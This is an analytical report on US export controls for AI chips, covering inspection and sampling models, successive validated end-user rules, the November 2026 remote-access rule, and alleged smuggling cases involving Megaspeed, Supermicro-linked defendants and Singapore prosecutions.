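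The known cases of chip smuggling look more like diversion concentrated at one bad site than diversion spread evenly across many. In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, two cases account for about 89 percent of the computing power. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and large schemes may be easier to notice than small ones.

More frequent visits to large sites help detect large losses. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that about 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Each visit would have to account for the whole site, since 420 checks on single chips would cover only 0.04 percent of a million. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. These figures are projections. Staffing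 is still a problem, because 70 visits a month is 840 a year, almost half the number of checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2025 for goods of every kind.

### What screening leaves behind

Screening applicants reduces the number of bad buyers that inspectors have to find. Suppose that 2 percent of 1,000 applicants are unsound, meaning that they would divert the goods, and that the committee catches 80 percent of them and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the sound applicants. All three rates are assumptions. The share of unsound applicants would be very hard to measure, because an unsound buyer whom nobody catches looks like a sound one.

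The committee refuses 16 of the 20 unsound applicants and admits four. It refuses 49 of the 980 sound applicants and admits 931. Unsound applicants therefore make up four of the 935 admitted, or 0.4 percent. But about three-quarters of the refusals go to sound applicants, who can still apply for ordinary licences.

The result is less impressive when measured by volume of goods. A buyer who resells chips can use far more than one who only runs them, so suppose each unsound buyer orders ten times as much as a sound one. The four unsound buyers then receive 40 of every 971 chips, or 4.1 percent. Screening still helps a lot, since unsound buyers would otherwise have received 17 percent. But a government that reported only the share of unsound buyers would understate the problem tenfold. A limit on quantity would reduce the difference, though the published VEU list for China had none.

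Inspectors can use the same imbalance by choosing buyers in proportion to their orders. If they visit 50 of the 935 buyers this way, they have about an 88 percent chance of reaching at least one of the four, compared with about 20 percent if they choose at random.

### When diversion pays

Inspections can also prevent diversion by making it a bad bet. For a buyer who cares only about money, the condition is

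chance of detection × penalty > gain

This version assumes that the buyer keeps the gain even if caught, for instance because the goods have been sold and the money is out of reach. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) derives the condition for a buyer who loses the gain when caught. The chance of being caught times the penalty must exceed the chance of escaping times the gain, which is easier to achieve.

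Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the chance of a check times the fine should equal the fare. The real figures roughly matched this rule, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. An average inspection rate overstates the risk to people who know an inspector is coming, and BIS normally announces its visits.

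Certification changes all three terms:

- **Detection.** The buyer no longer faces a review before each shipment, but accepts inspections and record-keeping. The chance of detection rises only if the visits take place. In China the United States gave up the reviews before it had an agreement on visits.
- **Penalty.** A certified buyer can lose its status. This is a heavy penalty for a company that expects years of legitimate orders, and almost none for a front company that plans to disappear.
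- **Gain.** A buyer who can receive large quantities without a licence for each shipment can divert more before anyone looks. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the likely profits from just three reported chip-smuggling cases at more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

Suppose an established data center operator and a front company could each make $100 million by diverting chips, and each would be fined $40 million if caught. The operator would also lose $960 million of future business, so diversion would lose it money on average if the chance of detection were above 10 percent. The front company has no future business to lose, so it would come out $60 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. If the authorities could also seize the $100 million, a detection rate a little above 71 percent would deter it. These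 amounts are invented, but they show why one inspection rate can't suit every certified buyer. Officials have to guard against front companies by screening buyers carefully before certifying them and by recovering the proceeds of diversion.

Buyers will also take the penalty less seriously if officials seldom impose it. A penalty imposed after only one detection in ten deters no better than a penalty a tenth the size imposed every time. BIS weakened its own threat this way when it could not verify some parties in its Russia-related checks but left most of them off the Unverified List.

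### Buyers who react to the inspector

So far the chance of detection has been a fixed number, but a dishonest buyer will try to lower it. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this contest. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control studies in the 1960s and treats the evidence as something the inspected party can manipulate. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) explains that this differs from quality control, because a faulty product doesn't try to avoid the inspector.

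An inspector with only a few visits also has to decide when to make them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who spreads a few visits over a longer period while the other side can count them. With one visit a year, four quarters to choose from, and a penalty for being caught equal to the gain from cheating, the solution is to visit in the first quarter with a probability of one in five. If the visit hasn't yet happened, the probability rises to one in four in the second quarter and one in three in the third, and the inspector always visits in the last. Over the year, each of the first three quarters has a 20 percent chance of a visit and the last has a 40 percent chance. Late visits are more valuable because they leave less unwatched time afterwards.

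Even under this schedule, a buyer who diverts goods makes an average profit of 60 percent of the gain. If the inspector commits to the schedule in advance, the buyer in the model complies as long as a visit is still to come. A certification scheme should therefore avoid a fixed annual quota of visits, because a buyer who has had this year's visit knows there won't be another until next year.

Commitment also matters because, as Avenhaus shows, constant honesty is not a stable outcome of the basic game when inspections can produce false alarms. If every buyer is honest, visits bring only costs and false alarms, so the inspector does better by stopping, which makes cheating worthwhile again. An inspector can escape this cycle by credibly announcing a policy and keeping to it. That is a good argument for writing a minimum number of visits into the rules, which the China programme did not do.

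An inspection rate that deters buyers may still miss most of those who cheat anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. With Gan's illustrative values, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is just enough to make secret development unattractive, but a country that tried it would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Under Gan's formula, cutting that success rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. The same distinction between deterring cheaters and catching them applies to certified buyers, because some will misjudge the odds or answer to a government that doesn't care about the fine.

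### Sampling AI chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed inspecting random samples of AI chips to detect forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine these records and confirm the chips' serial numbers. Each check would show whether the owner still had the chip and what the chip had been doing. The required sample size follows from the urn formula, adjusted for the chance that a chip recorded nothing.

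Large training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. For an owner with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 within 30 days of its end would take about 24,300 checks a year. For PaLM, a Google model that needed about eight times as much computing, it would take about 3,000. Shavit also estimated that in a world with 10 million chips more powerful than the H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each could do 1,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimates all depend on assumptions about hardware and on a recording system that did not exist.

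Several owners could also split a forbidden run, each using only a small share of its own chips. An inspector who sampled one owner's chips would then probably find nothing. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one, but this requires many more checks and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applied the simpler formula to exports. If 10,000 of a million exported chips were missing, 229 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one. Repeating this every six months means checking roughly one chip in 2,000 each year. Owners would mail the selected chips to a nearby American commercial office at short notice, so inspectors would not have to visit every site. CNAS estimated the cost at about $11 million a year, mostly for staff.

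Avellar and Grunewald revived the idea in 2026, with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours for sending a chip. They cite a study that suggests the disruption would be small. It tracked 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center and found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. That is nine in 2,000, and postal checks would add about one more. But the offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica, and BIS would still need the register.

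CNAS also suggests checking trusted firms less often. That saves effort if the trust is justified, but it means fewer checks where a mistaken certificate does the most harm. Suppose trusted firms hold half of the million chips, inspectors check those chips at a tenth of the rate they check the others, and all 10,000 missing chips come from a trusted firm. The same 229 checks would then have about a 35 percent chance of detecting the loss, instead of 90 percent.

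## The rules written for buyers of AI chips

The United States began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to a wider group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS thought some operators there could run data centers securely enough to buy chips without a licence for each shipment, so in October 2024 it created a form of VEU status for them.

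### Approving a data center

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) kept the existing scheme for China and India and renamed it General VEU. Data center VEU applied in any country where the chips needed a licence, except those under an American arms embargo, such as China. An approved operator could receive chips and most other controlled goods a data center needs.

Crosby and Lopez-Casero (2024), in *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization*, describe the change as an expansion of a long-standing programme. The same four departments would decide on applications, but BIS acknowledged that the new status had more barriers to entry, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Besides the usual details of its owners, subsidiaries and sites, a data center operator had to describe:

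- its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it from naming them;
- any dealings with organisations on American sanctions and export blacklists;
- the physical security of each site, and which employees could enter it or log in;
- its network, its service providers and its plans for cybersecurity;
- how much computing power each intended use required;
- how it would keep prohibited suppliers out.

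Officials could compare the estimate of computing power with the order. If an operator wanted 20,000 chips for work that needed 2,000, officials could ask about the other 18,000. The weakness was that the buyer supplied the estimate, as happens with some national estimates of pseudoephedrine needs.

BIS also told interested companies that their governments would need to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be used safely and securely. This was an improvement on the China programme, which had begun without an agreement on visits. But a government can give assurances and still obstruct inspectors later, as Jordan did with the Swiss.

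Approval would come in a letter, with conditions that depended on the risks. BIS's examples included keeping out anyone who worked for a blacklisted organisation and limiting the computing power supplied to companies or countries of concern. An operator could move chips between its approved sites in the same country, but it could not pass them to another company there and needed separate authorisation to send them abroad.

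The half-yearly reports had to cover the chips in stock, when they had arrived and who had received them, how the operator was using its computing power, and what each customer was doing with it. A chip delivered on 1 January would appear in the report due on 15 July, much sooner than it would in the China programme's annual reports.

American officials could visit to review the records behind the reports. An inspector with an inventory could choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Checking the customers would be harder, because a chip looks the same whoever is using it. The inspector would have to rely on the operator's logs and contracts, and on the operator having identified its customers correctly.

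BIS does not appear to have approved any operator. An approval would be public, since exporters could use the new status only for companies that BIS named on its public VEU list. The agency had expected only ten applications. It applied a general paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes to each, which is unrealistic for an application that includes a customer list, a network plan and a cybersecurity plan. Operators also had little time to apply before BIS rewrote the scheme three and a half months later.

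### Two tracks for the whole world

BIS issued the *AI Diffusion Rule* on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for a group of close allies. It also added controls on the most advanced AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies willing to accept security measures.

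The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The measure lets officials add up chips of different kinds.

For most countries that were neither in the allied group nor under an arms embargo, the rule capped ordinary licensed sales at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data center operators could get more by becoming validated end-users (VEUs), and the rule gave them two tracks for doing so.

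A universal VEU had to have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country. One approval let it build data centers in many countries, as long as it told BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. A national VEU needed a separate approval for each country. Companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries were eligible for national status, but BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required those from outside the allied group to have an arrangement between their government and the US government. A national VEU's ceiling rose to about 5.06 billion TPP by the end of 2027, the equivalent of 320,000 H100s.

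Universal VEUs had limits on location instead. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have had up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the allied group and up to 70,000 of those in a single country such as India.

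These limits grew with the company. If it doubled its capacity at home and abroad, it could place 140,000 chips in India without a new approval. The shares kept most computing power in allied countries but didn't cap the amount elsewhere, and that amount matters more than the share if someone seizes a site or a government changes sides.

Officials could not enforce a share without knowing the company's total. The supplement therefore required the VEU to count the chips at each facility twice a year, including the facilities of all its parents and subsidiaries. The count had to account for chips the company had lost, damaged, moved or resold. It would have given BIS part of the register that random inspections need.

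### Parents, guards and windows

The supplement also partly solved the problem of Hua Hong NEC, the Chinese chipmaker whose parent had not signed any promise. The Diffusion Rule required the whole corporate family to have no ties, including joint research, with foreign military and intelligence users. A VEU had to report any stake held by a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, except very small holdings in companies listed on allied stock exchanges.

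The requirements for buildings and staff were unusually specific. Data centers had to meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country under an arms embargo.

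The supplement also covered chips in transit and required operators to report thefts within 30 days. These measures mainly protect an honest operator from theft and spying. Guards can't stop an operator from selling its own chips, and the assessor would have certified the site's security rather than the customers' identities.

Other conditions covered how the chips were used, so an inspector could not have checked compliance just by counting chips. Without permission, a VEU could not train the most advanced models outside the allied group, or rent out computing power for that purpose to companies from outside it. It could adapt such a model if this took no more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. It had to keep the weights of advanced models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them, so that nobody could copy a whole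 model unnoticed.

### Dropped two days before it applied

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and JD Supra (2025) reports that the baseline security duties would have started only in January 2026. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes earlier protests from industry and American partners and allies. The new administration largely agreed, arguing that the rule would have burdened American companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners.

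There is therefore no evidence of how well the two tracks would have worked. Export filing codes existed for both, as the official notice *New BIS License Types C76* describes, but a filing code doesn't show that anyone held the status. The complaint about second-class partners is partly fair, because a country's cap applied to every buyer there without VEU status, however trustworthy. But without caps the government has to judge buyers one by one, and the caps were introduced partly because those judgments can go badly wrong.

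The rule stayed on the books for the next 18 months, but nobody enforced it. Exporters had trouble working out which older requirements still applied, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS had to remind them in May 2026. The most important was a headquarters test. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

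### From the buyer to the buyer's customers

The headquarters test did not cover companies that rented chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to receive chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could use the same chips over a network if a Malaysian operator owned them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export rules did not apply to supplying computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

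The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changes this for large customers. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The rule applies wherever the data center is, so an exporter could need a licence to supply one in Norway. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

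BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since these companies already needed a licence to receive the chips. It argues that they could use rented chips to train models for military and intelligence work, such as cyberattacks and weapons development. BIS will consider applications case by case. In January it had already agreed to consider some sales to China itself on the same basis (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), so its policy is not simply to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where other documents use "Artificial Intelligence".

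The agency did not draft the rule alone, and may have drafted little of it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### How much is significant?

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

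A data center could supply covered companies with 757 H100s (11,984,824 TPP) without the new licence, but 758 (12,000,656 TPP) would exceed the threshold. That many chips fit in 95 eight-chip servers, a tiny part of a modern AI data center.

At 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit operations, a reasonable assumption for training, 758 H100s would take a little over a year to do 10^25 operations. Shavit calculated how many inspections the world would need for training runs of that size. A company could therefore do research and run many existing models within the threshold, but it would need far more chips to train a leading model in a few months.

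The threshold is fixed, so as chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to exceed it. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. Whether that is too strict depends on how quickly the dangerous uses of AI become cheaper, and regulators would have to amend the threshold to account for that.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance their work as one system. If an operator supplies a Chinese company with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. The definition makes sense because large computing jobs can run across several sites. But most cloud companies connect their data centers to some extent, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues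 in the public comments.

The licence requirement does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exclusion, an operator might need a licence to serve a Chinese online shop. But the same chips can train other models, so the exclusion depends on what the customer is running. A cloud operator may know that only from the customer.

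### A deadline and five countries

The rule also applies after delivery. An operator that bought chips to serve other customers needs a licence if it later begins to supply a covered company above the threshold. Companies with VEU status had to report when they had changed, but the scheme put no such duty on other operators. The new rule covers any operator with the chips, though officials still depend largely on the operator to notice that its customers have changed and to report it.

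BIS gives data centers that were already supplying covered companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Johnson instead describes the 90 days as a period for companies with pending chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period. An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat is vague, but it could deter an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips. It would be much less effective against one that doesn't.

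Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies whoever the data center's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need these licences if the exporter files reports, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

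The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that these countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. In 2024 BIS asked governments for assurances in support of particular operators, but now a government that ignores diversion can lose access for its whole country, even if it gave no assurances.

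### What remains of data center VEU

The November rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, though Morrison Foerster says it removes "most of" the earlier rule. It drops the controls on model weights, for example, but keeps an exception for chip manufacturing. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention validated end-users, so it leaves unclear whether the October 2024 version of data center VEU is available again. The Diffusion Rule's conditions are unlikely to have survived unchanged, because several of them refer to the abolished control on model weights.

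This makes little difference to existing operators if none ever had the status, but it could matter a good deal in the five countries. The 2024 version applied wherever the chips needed a licence, except in the embargoed countries. If it is in force, a careful Malaysian operator could seek one approval instead of a licence for each purchase. If it isn't, that operator cannot earn easier treatment through its record, while an American competitor in Malaysia gets it because of where it is headquartered.

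### Firm, site, country or customer

The three designs differ mainly in what officials have to judge.

| | Data center VEU, 2024 | Universal and national VEU, 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | The operator's record, owners and plans | The operator and its whole corporate family | Headquarters matter, but no firm earns trusted status |
| Site | Approval for named data centers | Detailed security standards | No approval of sites; linked sites count together |
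| Country | Host government gives assurances | Caps, location shares and agreements between governments | Licences for five more countries, with an exclusion for American firms |
| Customer | Operator discloses customers and their use | Limits on training and on certain users | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP for companies that meet the headquarters test |

Approving a firm works best when the firm uses the goods itself, as the chip factories in the China programme did. A cloud operator's customers can change within hours, so a committee that studied the operator last year knows nothing about customers who have joined since. Approving a site helps inspectors find the chips, and the site's guards make theft less likely, but neither the approval nor the guards reveal who is using the chips over a network.

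The November rule deals with customers directly. It tests where a company is headquartered, which is easier to establish than the company's intentions but only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The test treats a Chinese drug company and a Chinese arms manufacturer alike at first, and the licensing officer has to tell them apart. A company based elsewhere may be renting chips on behalf of either. The rule covers that arrangement, but only an operator that investigates its customers is likely to discover it.

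BIS therefore requires data centers and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers' owners. In effect, thousands of private companies now have to make the kind of judgement that a committee of four departments made for VEU applicants. These companies know their customers better than officials do, but they have no access to intelligence reports and lose money when they turn a customer away.

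### The lawyers' objections

Morrison Foerster's sharpest criticism is that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese and other covered companies remote access. Operators have a good argument, because BIS had said since 2009 that cloud computing was outside its rules, and a company that planned a data center around that advice could hardly have expected BIS to question its legality later. The government has good reasons to close the gap for future projects, but it can do that without suggesting that earlier ones broke the law.

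The other objection is that BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments, although the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows this. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a policy institute, which says that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies and other times of need. The case for speed is that a warning would have given covered companies time to sign contracts and operators time to stock up on chips. But without earlier comments, BIS loses advice when it is most useful. Some commenters on the China programme had foreseen the trouble over inspections.

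The deadlines make this worse. Comments on the new rule are due by 19 January 2027, and existing data centers need their licences by 17 February. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. At that rate, an operator would have to apply by about 17 December to get an answer in time, a month before the period for commenting on the threshold ends.

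## How restricted AI chips passed the checks on buyers

Before November 2026, an American company generally needed no licence to sell advanced AI chips to a buyer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. The main exception was the headquarters test, which required a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent was based in China. Sellers rather than a committee of officials checked the other buyers, often with little to go on except the buyers' own papers. American and Singaporean prosecutors have since brought cases over server sales worth billions of dollars, and several of the cases involve those three countries.

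### Megaspeed's unclear owners

Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore, is the largest buyer now under public suspicion. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. *Covert Compute*, by the research group C4ADS (2026), puts Megaspeed's total imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the larger one may include whole servers and later deliveries.

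Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate* (2026). It had no revenue in 2023 and more than $294 million in 2024. A seller could reasonably have asked who was paying for the orders, although this growth is not evidence of a crime, since other AI cloud companies have also grown quickly on borrowed money.

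Megaspeed's ownership mattered legally because, if its ultimate parent was in China, the headquarters test required a licence for the chips even if they never left Southeast Asia. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, tried to find Tan Yong Pong, the Singaporean behind the company. The address of his investment firm led them to a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of the firm. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) describes similarly odd premises. C4ADS found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China. These findings justified an investigation but don't prove Chinese control. Tan has since signed a public statement as Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive.

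### A check in Singapore, servers in Malaysia

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, at least five months after the inquiry began. The two departments did not say whether anyone had warned Nvidia earlier.

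Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations about server purchases. On 24 June, BIS agents carried out a post-shipment check at Megaspeed in the presence of Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only then, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

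The visit could not have established where all the chips were. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Inspectors in Singapore could question managers and read company records, but to count the servers they needed access to the sites in Malaysia and a list of serial numbers. Neither government has published what the visit found.

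Singapore also needed records from the supplier, the American server maker Supermicro. The ministry complains that Supermicro gave Singapore's police limited cooperation, and that the American authorities provided little help after Singapore first asked in July 2025. This is only Singapore's account, and American investigators may have been reluctant to share evidence because they were preparing a case against people linked to Supermicro.

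In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. The police gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit exports to China. In November 2026 it promised to cooperate with American investigators and hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Officials would still have to check the census results against sellers' records.

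### Charges over Megaspeed's orders

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Prosecutors brought charges on 8 December but did not charge the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as defendants. Prosecutors had already charged Liaw and Chang in March in a case linked to Supermicro.

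Prosecutors allege that Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, financed servers for Megaspeed and helped arrange their shipment to China. They also allege that he used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. Some of the chips allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Shao is a fugitive, and no court has tested these claims.

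If the allegations are true, they expose a weakness in Nvidia's "no sell" list. A seller that searches its records for Megaspeed will not find orders another company placed in its own name. The seller also has to check whether the named company has the money, buildings and electricity to use the servers itself.

### Could the seller have said no?

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell complete machines to cloud companies or distributors. Nvidia may therefore know less about the final buyer than the server maker does. But it sees demand across server makers, so it could notice if several of them were supplying the same little-known company.

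It also has a financial reason not to examine buyers too closely. A customer may order billions of dollars of hardware, and an employee who blocks the sale may have to justify that to managers who want the revenue.

A reported personal relationship makes the independence of the checks a more pressing question. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia when it made these sales, was having an affair with the businesswoman who previously led Megaspeed. A month earlier, the AP had been unable to confirm reports of the affair. According to Scribner, the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. There is also no public evidence that he influenced the checks on Megaspeed.

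It matters for export control whether Nvidia's compliance staff could have refused the order if they had doubts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia had no compliance chief in November 2026. That is little evidence of who was responsible when the chips were sold, but the board's inquiry could establish it. A seller can protect decisions to refuse an order by letting compliance staff stop a sale without the chief executive's approval and report directly to the board.

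### What the other cases have in common

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. In the main public cases, the buyers' papers hid either who was behind the buyer or who would end up with the servers.

| Case | What the papers failed to show | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Its true owner is disputed, as are the final holders of its chips | Under criminal investigation, but not charged |
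| Supermicro-linked case, New York | The final holder and, in Shao's alleged orders, the company behind the buyer | One guilty plea; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Servers declared for Thailand | The final holder | Prosecutors have charged three people |
| Front company in Tampa | The people behind the buyer | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | The final holder | The company and its owner have pleaded guilty |
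| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | The final holder | Prosecutors have charged people and companies |

The Supermicro-linked case is the largest. In the original March indictment, prosecutors accused Liaw, Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China (The Washington Times, 2026). The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Supermicro.

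Sun, a contractor linked to Supermicro, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt or that all $2.5 billion of equipment reached China.

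The case also shows the limits of relying on sellers. Questioning buyers more closely helps little if somebody working with the seller already knows that the stated destination is false. The chemical company Alcolac had the same problem in the 1980s. A government can reduce the risk by confirming large orders directly with the buyer, using contact details that did not come from the salesperson.

In another case from 2026, prosecutors accuse three people of ordering servers for Thailand that they intended to send to China. The alleged conspiracy began in mid-2023, and the unnamed supplier is probably Supermicro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Confirming that the servers had arrived in Thailand would not have ruled out diversion, because they could have been shipped elsewhere afterwards.

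The four men in the Florida case allegedly used a fake real estate business in Tampa to move hundreds of chips through Malaysia to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the route also included Thailand. The indictment alleges that the Chinese military wanted such chips to design and test weapons. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a department official described falsified paperwork and fake contracts.

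Commerce Department reviewers would ask a VEU applicant whether the goods suited its business, and a real estate company would have struggled to explain an order for hundreds of AI chips. But a sale to a company in Florida is not an export, so certification of foreign buyers would not have covered it, and the supplier may have had no export papers to complete.

Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Officials seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. The wider smuggling ring had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips, according to The Wire China. Many were H200s. On the day officials announced the case, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, which could make smuggling them less profitable. The government at least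 knows the declared buyer in an approved sale, but has no reliable record of smuggled chips.

### Singapore prosecutes the false promise

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors cannot charge a company for breaking an American licensing rule. Instead, they have charged companies and their officers with lying to suppliers.

Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes charges over statements made to Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use their servers. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three key officers of the Aperia group allegedly claimed that one of its companies would be the end user. A fourth person, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that another company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to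 20 years in prison.

The police also seized about S$1 million and barred the disposal of a house worth about S$55 million. In November, prosecutors charged another person and two more companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026).

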